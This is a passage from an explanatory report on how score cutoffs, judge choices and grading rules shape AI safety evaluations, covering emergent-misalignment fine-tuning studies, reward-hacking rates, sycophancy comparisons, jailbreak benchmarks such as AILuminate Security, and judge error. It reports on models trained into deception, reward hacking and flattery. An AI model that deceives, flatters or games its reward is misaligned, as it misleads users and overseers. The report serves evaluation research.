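The shift is the increase in a behaviour's rate divided by the largest possible increase. If a behaviour rises from 70% to 82%, the shift is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The same 12-point rise from 0% gives a shift of only 0.12. This measure makes high starting rates easier to compare with low ones, but it can also make a modest change in a common behaviour look large.

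Domingues and colleagues then recalculated everything with alignment cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and coherence cuts of 30, 50 and 70. For each of the 15 pairs of cuts, they compared the order of the eight models with the order under the usual rule. The rank correlation averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.976, the value produced by swapping two neighbouring models. The sizes of the shifts were also fairly stable. For every model with a meaningful shift, the standard deviation across the 15 pairs was between 3% and 12% of the average.

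This is good evidence that nobody could rearrange this ranking by choosing a convenient cut, but several features of the study made a stable ranking likely. The models were far apart, with average shifts from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The only swaps were among four models in the middle, with shifts between 0.197 and 0.236. Each model's result was averaged over 13 datasets and up to eight behaviours, and the judges' scores were probability-weighted, which prevents ties at the cut. A comparison of two similar models on eight questions would have none of these advantages.

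Switching the judge between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini didn't change the order of the eight models either, although the two judges sometimes disagreed about individual answers (their kappa was 0.80). This is compatible with the finding that GPT-5 mini more than doubled a rate, because a stricter judge can raise every model's rate without changing which model has the highest. However, all these rankings rest on one training run per model and dataset, so a different random seed might change the order even where a different cut doesn't.

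A stable order is also little evidence of what the models do. Domingues and colleagues asked their 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original work and found 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates. In 68% of those pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0% on the eight questions, yet their shift on discrimination was 0.18. No choice of cut would have made this shift visible in the misalignment rate alone, because the eight questions barely cover discrimination.

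### How a cut changes the size of an effect

Researchers also use misalignment rates to judge whether a treatment works, and the cut affects how large the benefit appears. Suppose a treatment raises a model's average alignment from 40 to 45, again with a standard deviation of 15. The share of answers below 20 falls by 4 percentage points, the share below 30 by 9 and the share below 40 by 13. The rate falls at every cut because the whole distribution moved up, but if two models' distributions cross, the cut can change which model has the higher misalignment rate.

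A study can add another cut when it summarises the treatment's results. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example to give the same answer to differently worded prompts. They fine-tuned seven open models to misbehave in four ways, applied these methods, and measured the change. The changes varied so much between runs that their main result is the percentage of runs in which misalignment fell. This puts a cut at zero, so a fall of 0.1 points counts as much as a fall of 50 points.

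The percentage of runs that improved and the average change can give quite different impressions of a treatment. In one comparison, models trained on their own most likely answers. Emergent misalignment fell in 80% of 20 runs, but by an average of only 0.8 points. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points. The treatment looks slightly better for emergent misalignment if we count runs, but the average drop in reward hacking was about nine times as large. Some of that gap reflects the starting points, since across the whole study reward hacking began at 76% on average and emergent misalignment at 18%.

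Africa and Mani also call a method "non-neutral" if it changes the average rate by more than a chosen threshold. For emergent misalignment, three of the seven methods are non-neutral at a threshold of 5 points and two at a threshold of 10. The method that qualifies only at the lower threshold reduced the rate by 5.3 points, just enough to qualify. Africa and Mani report the average changes alongside these labels, so readers can see how close each method is to the threshold.

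### Coherence as a second cut

Since an answer has to pass the coherence cut before it can count as misaligned, a model can lower its misalignment rate by becoming incoherent. Nadaf's experiment shows this at doses above 0.30:

| | Dose 0.30 | Dose 0.50 | Dose 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless pattern: coherent answers | 98.1% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Reckless pattern: coherent and misaligned | 45.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
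| Reckless pattern: average alignment | 38.8 | 7.0 | 28.6 |
| Random pattern: coherent answers | 100% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern: coherent and misaligned | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Random pattern: average alignment | 94.7 | 72.1 | 21.3 |

When the dose rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the misalignment rate in the second row fell from 45.4% to 5.4% because hardly any answers were coherent enough to count. Of the answers that were still coherent, 87.4% were misaligned, so the second row alone could wrongly suggest that the model recovered.

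Average alignment doesn't have this problem at a dose of 0.50, where it drops to 7.0, but it has a similar one at 0.75. At that dose it climbs back to 28.6, although the model no longer produces any coherent text. The random pattern caused almost no misaligned answers at any dose, yet average alignment with it still fell to 21.3 once the text became nonsense. A judge can't sensibly rate the values expressed in nonsense, so the average is informative only for coherent answers.

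The relationship between the figures is roughly

misalignment rate among all answers = share coherent × misalignment rate among coherent answers

The product for a dose of 0.50 is 4.1%, not 5.4%, probably because Nadaf averages within each question first. Suppose a developer tries to repair a misaligned model with further training. Before the training, 98 of 100 answers are coherent, and 45 of those are misaligned. Afterwards, only 10 are coherent, and 9 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate falls from 45% to 9% among all answers but rises from 46% to 90% among coherent ones. The training has damaged the model, but a chart of the rate among all answers would make the repair look successful.

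The rate among coherent answers isn't enough either. Nadaf's 87.4% rests on about 33 of 700 answers, and the few that stay coherent after such a large disturbance may not be typical. Publishing the coherent share next to the rate lets readers see when this is a problem. It also removes an ambiguity, because researchers divide by different totals. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found 54 misaligned answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, which is 5.9% of the 918 coherent answers but 4.5% of all 1,200.

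How often the coherence cut matters in ordinary fine-tuning varies by study. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, every answer passed, so the cut had no effect. In the study by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, almost a quarter of the answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes failed. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers for all eight models, by 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral.

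Domingues and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the items that had a valid score both before and after fine-tuning. The results correlated perfectly with the originals across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour, so it's unlikely that dropped questions caused the shifts. The repeat analysis can't show what the model would have said in place of its incoherent answers if it had remained fluent.

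### Whether training passes through a real transition

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sudden change during fine-tuning that doesn't depend on a misalignment rate. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on narrow harmful data. The direction of an adapter's weights rotated abruptly during training, and they linked this to a sharp change in behaviour. The rotation is the stronger evidence because it is measured from the weights, without a judge or a cut. The behavioural change is harder to interpret because a cut can make a gradual shift look sudden. The rotation may be partly a result of using small adapters, which have few directions in which to change.

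Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, compared the whole distribution of a model's outputs at different points in fine-tuning and estimated how much of the change came from particular qualities, such as alignment or wordiness. With this approach, researchers can detect a rapid change without first deciding which answers are misaligned. Behaviour also changed later than they would expect from the peak in the size of the training updates, so a sudden event inside the training process can't be used to tell when behaviour changes. A rapid change in outputs isn't necessarily a rapid change in alignment, because some of it may come from the model writing much shorter answers.

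*Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It failed to reproduce some of the reported signs of a transition, and it traced an apparent return to alignment to the length of the responses. These results, from one set of experiments, don't refute the other signs, especially the rotation of the weights. But anyone plotting misalignment over training needs to check response length as well as coherence.

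Nadaf's measurements count against a late transition, at least in one model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code with three random seeds and measured the relative probability of misaligned answers at six points. By step 20 of 375, the average had made 95% of its total rise. In separate runs on reckless financial advice, the misalignment rate was 30.0% a quarter of the way through training and 27.7% at the end. Any sudden change came before the first measurement in each experiment, so neither can show whether the rise was sudden. Training on the educational version of the code produced nearly as large a rise, so the early rise in the first experiment is mostly unrelated to bad intent.

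An exploratory study posted on a forum varied the share of bad training data instead of the training step. The model's internal activations had already moved 28% of the way when 5% of the data was bad, while judges flagged little before the share reached 50%. The model may change internally well before its behaviour does, or the cut alone could produce a similar gap. In the invented example, a model that has moved 28% of the way from an average alignment of 85 to one of 40 has an average of about 72. Only about one in 400 of its answers would score below 30 and be judged misaligned under the usual rule, even though its behaviour had changed as much as its activations. Average alignment at each share of bad data would help to distinguish the two explanations. Activations can also move for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as a new subject or writing style.

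The evidence that the weights of small adapters change abruptly is therefore better than the evidence that models become misaligned abruptly. To test the second claim, a team could repeat the fine-tuning with many random seeds, save a copy of the model every few steps from the start, and plot the average alignment of coherent answers of similar length. The team would have to plot each run separately, because runs that drop sharply at different steps can average out to a smooth decline. If the average dropped sharply within individual runs, neither the cut at 30 nor a loss of fluency could explain it.

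## Comparing models when the cut can reverse the order

When Domingues and colleagues ranked fine-tuned models, moving the cuts barely changed the order, but other rankings can reverse. A model's cumulative score distribution gives the share of its rollouts that score below each value. Moving the cut can reverse the order of two models exactly when their cumulative distributions cross.

A model's exceedance rate is the share of its rollouts that score at or above the cut. If one model's rate is at least as high as another's at every cut, no cut can reverse their order. If the first model's rate is higher at one cut and lower at another, an evaluator can get either order by choosing where to cut.

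Take a new pair of models whose flattery scores follow bell curves. Model A averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and Model B averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their exceedance rates are:

| Cut | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69% | 50% | 31% | 16% | 7% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Model B | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

With the cut at 5, B looks worse. With the cut at 7, A looks worse. For two bell curves with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the crossing point is

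c = (σ_A μ_B − σ_B μ_A) / (σ_A − σ_B)

which here is (2 × 5 − 1 × 4) / (2 − 1) = 6. Bell curves with different spreads always cross once, but often at a point that no rollout could reach. If A averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, the curves would cross at 35, far beyond the end of a ten-point scale, and B would look worse at every usable cut.

### Which order matters for severe cases

Someone who worries about severe flattery should prefer B, even though its average is higher. In a million conversations, A would score above 9 about 6,200 times and B about 32 times. These counts assume that scores follow the bell curves even far from the average, so an evaluator should count severe cases directly instead of estimating them from the average and spread.

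When two curves don't cross, the average gives the same order as every cut, however the evaluator numbers the points on the scale, as long as worse replies get higher numbers. When they do cross, the order of the averages depends on the numbering. The same is true of any score that weights harms by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Suppose flattery between 5 and 7 is mild, between 7 and 9 moderate, and above 9 severe. Weights of 1:2:3 give A 38 points per 100 rollouts and B 52, but the benchmark's weights reverse the order, giving A 88 and B 66.

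The benchmark's designers chose these weights by searching for a combination that kept the rankings stable. That stability isn't evidence that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

Rare harms matter more as more people use a model. If one reply in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million queries a day will give about one harmful reply daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, with 10,000 replies to each. A reply counted as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. When the models gave only their most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each failed on 1.6% of requests. With repeated sampling, Llama at first failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but it failed on more after 1,000 replies per request. After 10,000, Llama had failed at least once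 on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%.

The number of replies sampled per request acts as a cut. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, ten replies will usually include none that are harmful, but 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one. Sampling more replies therefore lowers the per-reply probability of harm at which a request tends to count as a failure.

Collecting 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method. They alter a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

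probability of harm ≈ average of h × p/q

For each reply, h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that the alteration made 2,000 times as likely counts as 1/2,000. 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's activations, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

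### Rankings that changed and rankings that held

Rewording a yes-or-no judge's instructions can move its hidden cut. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 differently worded prompts. All 12 defined harm the same way, but some made the judge stricter. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts.

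DeepSeek was nevertheless the worst model under every wording, and the order changed only in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine wordings, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89 between wordings. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under all 12. Zhang calls its position stable, but when Zhang resampled the requests to allow for chance, 51.5% of the samples had at least two wordings that gave opposite results for whether MiniMax or GPT-4.1 was safer.

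Copyright requests accounted for most of the sensitivity. Their rate of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

The wording of the prompts must have affected how the judge ranked the replies, as well as where it set the cut. Moving the cut alone, on the same replies, could not raise one model's rate and lower another's. But when the prompts asked for one overall verdict instead of a check of each claim, DeepSeek's average rate rose from about 23% to 30%, while MiniMax's fell from about 2.8% to 0.4%.

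A panel of judges has a more explicit cut, the number of votes needed to call a reply harmful. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two of the three models swap ranks at the two most permissive thresholds, but Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

OpenAI's comparison of two training methods may contain another reversal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model to refuse risky requests and another to give whatever help was safe. The second version gave slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but its unsafe replies to malicious requests in general were less severe. Suppose 10% of the first version's replies were unsafe and 40% of those were seriously harmful, while 12% of the second version's replies were unsafe and 20% of those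 were seriously harmful. The second would look worse if the cut separated safe from unsafe replies, but better if it separated seriously harmful replies from the rest, at 2.4% against 4%. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild, which would fit this pattern but doesn't confirm it.

Their human reviewers found no reversal. The reviewers rated replies to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, some innocent and some malicious, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). The second version had fewer replies rated 0 or 1 (10% compared with 13%) and a third fewer replies rated 0, so it looked safer at both cuts.

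Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) moved a cut and found the same order of models. In *VASTU*, they tested how well models predict which Reddit comments a community values, first counting the top 5% of comments by score as valued, then the top 1% and the top 10%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they repeated the test with only one model from each of four families, and the families' scores were fairly far apart in the main test. The benchmark also measures a skill rather than a disposition.

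*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a related check on models that researchers had rewarded for misbehaving. Judges from a different model family rescored samples of 250 to 300 items for four of the main measures. They agreed closely with the original judges (kappas of 0.88 to 0.99), and the comparisons between models came out the same. The check used the same rubric, so it can't show how a different cut would affect those comparisons.

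### False trends in the gap between two models

Even if two models never change places, a cut can make the gap between them appear to grow or shrink. Suppose Model C averages 7 for flattery and Model D averages 3, both with a standard deviation of 2. After further training, both improve by one point, which is half a standard deviation. They are still four points apart, but the gap between their exceedance rates changes (ignoring the ends of the scale):

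| Cut | Model C | Model D | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% → 31% | 2.3% → 0.6% | 48 → 30 |
| 5 | 84% → 69% | 16% → 7% | 68 → 62 |
| 3 | 98% → 93% | 50% → 31% | 48 → 62 |

The gap between C's and D's rates shrinks by about 17 points with the cut at 7, which makes C appear to be catching up, but grows by about 15 points with the cut at 3, which makes C appear to be falling behind. Using ratios instead of differences doesn't solve the problem. With the cut at 7, C's rate is 22 times D's before the training and 50 times D's afterwards, even though the difference between them shrinks.

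A model's rate changes most when many of its rollouts score close to the cut. For a small improvement,

reduction in the gap ≈ improvement × (height of C's curve at the cut − height of D's curve at the cut)

At 7, C's curve has a height of 0.199 per point and D's a height of 0.027. A one-point improvement should therefore reduce the gap by about 17 percentage points. At 3, the heights are reversed, so the gap grows.

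The same problem arose in American schools under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, which judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored above a cut called "proficient". Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with “proficiency”* that this percentage misrepresents trends in scores and gaps between groups. Judging schools this way also encourages them to concentrate on pupils near the cut. A developer judged only by its rate at 7 has a similar incentive, because turning 7s into 6s lowers the rate but turning 10s into 8s doesn't.

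Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, documented contradictory trends in the gaps between groups on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US test of school pupils. One measure of a gap compares the percentages of two groups above a cut, and another compares their scores at the same percentile, such as the two medians. When both groups' scores shift slightly, one measure can show the gap growing while the other shows it shrinking. For Models C and D, the gap between the medians stays at four points throughout.

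Holland's remedy is to show more of the data alongside any measure of the gap. Education Week's *Student Achievement* (2002) describes charts in which Holland plotted the percentage of fourth graders below each possible mathematics score, to show changes across the whole range. Ho likewise argues for analysing the whole distribution. US law has since changed, and states may now use measures of achievement other than the percentage proficient, according to Education Next's *Let’s Leave the Worst Parts of NCLB Behind*.

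If only the percentages are available, an analyst can convert them to positions on the standard normal curve. For C and D at a cut of 7, the positions are 0 and −2 before the training and −0.5 and −2.5 afterwards, so the gap is 2 standard deviations both times. The conversion works only if the scores follow normal curves with equal spreads. It would still give opposite orders for A and B at cuts of 5 and 7.

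### False effects from cutting two predictors

Researchers who want to explain why models differ often sort them into groups, such as large and small, or reasoning and non-reasoning, even though size and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers are both continuous. The psychologists Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney showed in 1993 that splitting two correlated predictors into groups can make one appear to have an effect when it has none. This undermined a common defence of splitting, that any effect still detected despite the loss of statistical power must be real.

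Suppose larger models tend to reason at greater length (a correlation of 0.5) and to resist flattery more (a correlation of 0.7), and that reasoning length has no effect of its own on resistance. Reasoning length will still correlate with resistance at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, because models that reason longer tend to be larger. An analysis that includes both size and reasoning length as continuous variables correctly gives reasoning length an effect of zero.

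Now split both variables at the median. If they follow bell curves, the four groups look like this, with averages in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Group | Share of models | Average size | Average resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, less reasoning | 33% | −0.90 | −0.63 |
| Small, more reasoning | 17% | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| Large, less reasoning | 17% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Large, more reasoning | 33% | 0.90 | 0.63 |

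Reasoning now seems to raise resistance by 0.21 standard deviations among small models and large models alike. But within each size group, the models that reason more are also larger, and we can't correct for this when each model's size is recorded only as "small" or "large".

MacCallum and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 cases with exactly these three correlations. In the uncut data, the coefficient for the second predictor was 0.00. After they split both predictors, its effect was statistically significant (F = 5.26, p = 0.02). Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the error is a bias that doesn't average out. In this example, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 22% of the time with 100 models and about two thirds of the time with 400.

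Splitting only one predictor can be even worse than splitting both. *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, including Maxwell and Delaney, 1996) gives formulas for the partial correlation, which here is the correlation between reasoning and resistance after adjusting for size. Its true value is 0. The formulas give 0.12 if the researcher splits both predictors, 0.17 if only size is split, and 0 if only reasoning is split. Size is the real cause, so the analysis needs its exact values to adjust for it fully. Splitting reasoning as well happens to reduce the false effect because it weakens every correlation that involves reasoning.

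Iacobucci and colleagues defend median splits only when the split predictor is unrelated to the others, so their defence doesn't cover this case. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputes even this limited defence and reports technical errors in their simulations.

Splitting can also create a false interaction, where one predictor's effect seems to depend on the other. Suppose resistance rises steeply with size among small models and levels off among large ones. If the better reasoners in each size group also tend to be larger, their extra size raises resistance more among the small models. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that reasoning increases resistance more in small models.

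Vargha and colleagues also corrected Cohen's formula for the correlation between two split variables. The formula multiplies the original correlation by 0.798 twice, which can't be right for a perfect correlation, because two identical variables remain identical after the same split. The mistake came from a 1940 textbook, whose authors assumed that the two split variables have a partial correlation of zero after adjusting for one of the originals.

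A researcher can avoid these false effects by keeping size continuous and fitting a curve if the effect of size levels off. Many models let users turn reasoning on and off or adjust its length. Comparing each model with itself at different settings holds size constant, so it tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing groups of models does.

### Plotting the exceedance rate at every cut

To check whether a ranking depends on the cut, an evaluator can plot each model's exceedance rate at every cut on one chart and claim an order only where the curves don't cross. This takes no new rollouts for a tool like Bloom, whose results Gupta and colleagues chart at a single cut. A logarithmic axis for the rates makes severe cases easier to compare, because 2.3% and 0.1% look almost the same on a linear one.

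Curves can cross, or fail to cross, by chance. With 100 rollouts per model, A would have about seven scores above 7 and B about two, but in 8% of such tests B would have at least as many as A. Because looking at every cut also raises the risk of a false alarm, the chart needs a margin of error that holds for the whole curve. A standard result gives one for scores of any shape:

margin = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

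Here n is the number of independent rollouts and α is the accepted risk that the true curve falls outside the margin at any point. With α at 5%, the margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 rollouts and 4.3 for 1,000. With 1,000 rollouts per model, the evaluator could usually be confident that B is worse at a cut of 5, where the rates differ by 19 points, but not that A is worse at a cut of 7, where they differ by only about 4.

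If severe flattery is the main concern, the evaluator can set the cut at 7 before testing and run a single comparison there. This takes about 340 rollouts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B. The evaluator could then report that A produces severe flattery more often, and publish the full curves so readers can see that B produces mild flattery more often.

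## Setting grades and pass marks for a decision

Exceedance curves describe two models better than any label does, but people who have to act on them still need a cutoff, even if the trait varies by degree. A company choosing between the models has to buy one or neither, a regulator has to permit a product or block it, and a developer has to release a model or keep working on it.

People also need results they can compare. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, wrote its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It reports that AI providers cite their own tests and each bank builds others, so auditors and examiners can compare very little across firms. This is an argument for a common scale, which doesn't need a cut until someone has to act on the results.

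### Deriving a cut from the costs of the two errors

Suppose a company is thinking of buying an assistant for its financial advisers. It will owe a $90,000 penalty if the assistant's long-run rate of flattery is above 15%. If it rejects an assistant that would have stayed within the limit, it loses $10,000 in savings. Let p be the probability that the assistant is over the limit. Then

expected cost of buying = p × $90,000

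expected cost of rejecting = (1 − p) × $10,000

The company should reject the assistant when buying has the higher expected cost, which happens when

p > cost of a wrong rejection / (cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a wrong purchase)

Here that is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. To turn this into a pass mark, the company needs to know what a test result implies about p. The table assumes that the test has 100 rollouts and that every long-run rate was equally likely before the test.

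| Flattering rollouts out of 100 | Chance of being over the limit | Expected cost of buying | Expected cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3% | $2,300 | $9,700 |
| 10 | 9% | $8,400 | $9,100 |
| 11 | 15% | $13,900 | $8,500 |
| 13 | 33% | $29,900 | $6,700 |
| 15 | 55% | $49,700 | $4,500 |

The legal limit is 15%, but the company should buy only if it sees 10 or fewer flattering rollouts. If the two errors cost the same, it could accept up to 14. With 1,000 rollouts and the original costs, it could accept up to 135, or 13.5%, because a larger test leaves less doubt. The safety margin that the AI Office asks for in its code can therefore be calculated, and it should shrink as the evidence grows. A company that already knows most assistants rarely flatter could also set a higher pass mark.

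Most harm has no sharp threshold like the penalty's at 15%. Suppose instead that each percentage point of flattery costs the company $2,000 a year and the assistant saves it $30,000 a year. These balance at 15%, so the cut belongs there even though nothing about the assistant changes at that point. Buying an assistant at 16% would lose only $2,000 a year, while buying one at 40% would lose $50,000. Verdicts are least reliable for models near the cut, but in this situation errors there also lose the least money.

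Both kinds of error harm the company in this example. When a developer decides whether to release a model, a wrong release may mostly harm users, while a wrong delay harms the developer. A developer that considered only the harm to itself would set the pass mark too leniently.

### How AILuminate turns replies into grades

MLCommons set the grade cutoffs for AILuminate, its safety benchmark, by comparing systems with each other. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted a single grade "to support Boolean decision-making" by nontechnical users, who might be deciding whether to buy or release a system.

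The benchmark tests chatbots with prompts that invite harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each category. A panel of judge models labels every reply violating or non-violating, and two divisions give the result:

score = violating replies / all replies

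ratio = system's score / reference system's score

MLCommons uses the second-best score among systems with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters as the reference score, so at least two such systems always earn Good or better.

| Grade | Requirement | Violating replies if the reference is at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Up to 5% |
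| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 5% to 15% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 15% to 30% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 30% or more |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports English results for 15 systems. Four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The table lists the grades without the scores, so a reader can't tell whether a system barely earned its Good or earned it easily. The grades also depend on the set-up, since Mistral Large earned Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output.

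Before five grades can be used for a yes-or-no decision, someone has to decide which of them count as a pass. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable level" in the next. "Competitive" compares a system with the market, while "minimum acceptable level" describes a pass mark, set at 1.5 times the reference system's share of violating replies. If the whole market is bad, a system can be competitive without being acceptable.

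MLCommons' grades for separate hazards don't account for how much harm an error could cause. In its *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, Good covers violation rates from 5.6% to 16.7% for hate and from 12.2% to 36.6% for weapons of mass destruction. A system that gave violating replies to 20% of the prompts in each category would be graded Fair for hate and Good for weapons. The limits are looser for weapons only because the reference system did worse on those prompts. Limits based on potential harm would probably be stricter, since one useful reply about such a weapon could contribute to many deaths.

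### Grades before and after an attack

MLCommons has since applied the same grades to jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested 39 text systems with ordinary prompts and again under attack, using the same judge and limits for both tests. The results page of MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists limits of 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference score of about 15.4%.

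All 39 systems did worse under attack. The average share of safe replies fell by 19.81 percentage points, from about 80% to 60%. Twenty-nine systems dropped by one grade and six dropped by two. The other four kept the same grade, so their grades did not show the decline.

The number of grades a system loses depends heavily on where it starts. These four cases are invented, but the limits are the real ones:

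| Violating replies | Increase in percentage points | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| 8% → 23% | 15 | None (Good) |
| 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 | Good to Fair |
| 7% → 24% | 17 | Very Good to Fair |
| 24% → 46% | 22 | None (Fair) |

The system whose rate rises from 7% to 24% loses two grades, while the one whose rate rises more, from 24% to 46%, keeps its grade. Goel and colleagues also report the fall in the share of safe replies, which they call the Resilience Gap. It would rank these four cases correctly, though like any rate it still depends on a yes-or-no label for each reply.

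The jailbreak benchmark is a draft. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In February MLCommons (2026) instead released version 0.7, which sets out a taxonomy and a method. MLCommons lists version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that the update adding French came out in February 2025.

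### Errors by the judge

Ghosh and colleagues say that the judging panel is the largest source of error they have observed in AILuminate, and that the resulting error band can span several grades. They designed the panel to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so it flags many harmless ones. The possible improvements they list include better estimates of this error and a graded safety score for each reply instead of a yes or no.

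They argue that the ratio largely protects the grades, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the reference system. The protection is only partial, because false alarms on both systems pull the ratio toward 1. Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply but also flags 10% of harmless ones. If 2% of a system's replies are harmful, the judge will flag 11.8% of them. If 8% of the reference system's replies are harmful, it will flag 17.2%. The system should be graded Very Good, since the true ratio is 0.25, but it is graded Good because the measured ratio is 0.69.

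Choosing a judge, like choosing a pass mark, involves weighing missed violations against false alarms. Goel and colleagues compared five candidates on a set built from 921 items with known labels. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. Another missed only 11.4% but wrongly flagged 75.9%, and a third missed 38.6% and wrongly flagged 12.9%. If harmful and harmless replies are equally common, their choice has the lowest expected loss as long as a missed violation is between about 0.8 and 8 times as bad as a false alarm. That range is wide, so the choice is easy to defend. Someone who thought a missed violation was 20 times as bad should prefer the judge that wrongly flags 75.9% of harmless replies, or look for a better one.

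If the chosen judge had flagged 29.7% of harmless replies from every system, even a perfectly safe system would have been graded Fair. But some systems were still graded Good under attack, which requires a score below 23.1%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of their harmless replies. Its error rate evidently varies by system, so subtracting an average error rate would not correct the grades. MLCommons says the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

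### When the reference system or the scoring changes

A system's grade can also change when the system hasn't. Suppose a chatbot gives violating replies to 12% of prompts. If the reference is at 10%, the ratio is 1.2 and the chatbot is graded Good. If better small models later lower the reference to 7%, the ratio rises to 1.71 and the same chatbot is graded Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve, and see this as a way to raise the standard over time. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product is competitive this year, but anyone tracking one product across several years needs the original scores.

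A weak reference has the opposite effect. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a draft for Chinese, the Good grade for hate covers violation rates from 16.5% to 49.4%, so a rate that would earn Poor in English can earn Good in Chinese. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and language differ. For weapons, Good extends to 89.5%, which puts the reference at about 60%. Under the formula, no system can earn Poor if the reference is above a third. Even a system that gave a violating reply to every weapons prompt would have a ratio of 1.68 and earn Fair.

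New scoring rules can have similar effects on other benchmarks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes rescoring 800 stored airline simulations from *τ²-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, under newer criteria. The verdict changed for 77 of them, with changes in both directions between pass and fail. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. A report should therefore state the version of the scoring rules, as well as the version of the model, next to each grade.

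### Pass marks in codes and standards

The AI Office's code lets the developer decide where to cut the scale. Dispositions are optional in the code's risk tiers, so a developer can define the tiers without setting a pass mark for any disposition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers sample text in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the code and has placeholder sections for a developer to fill in.

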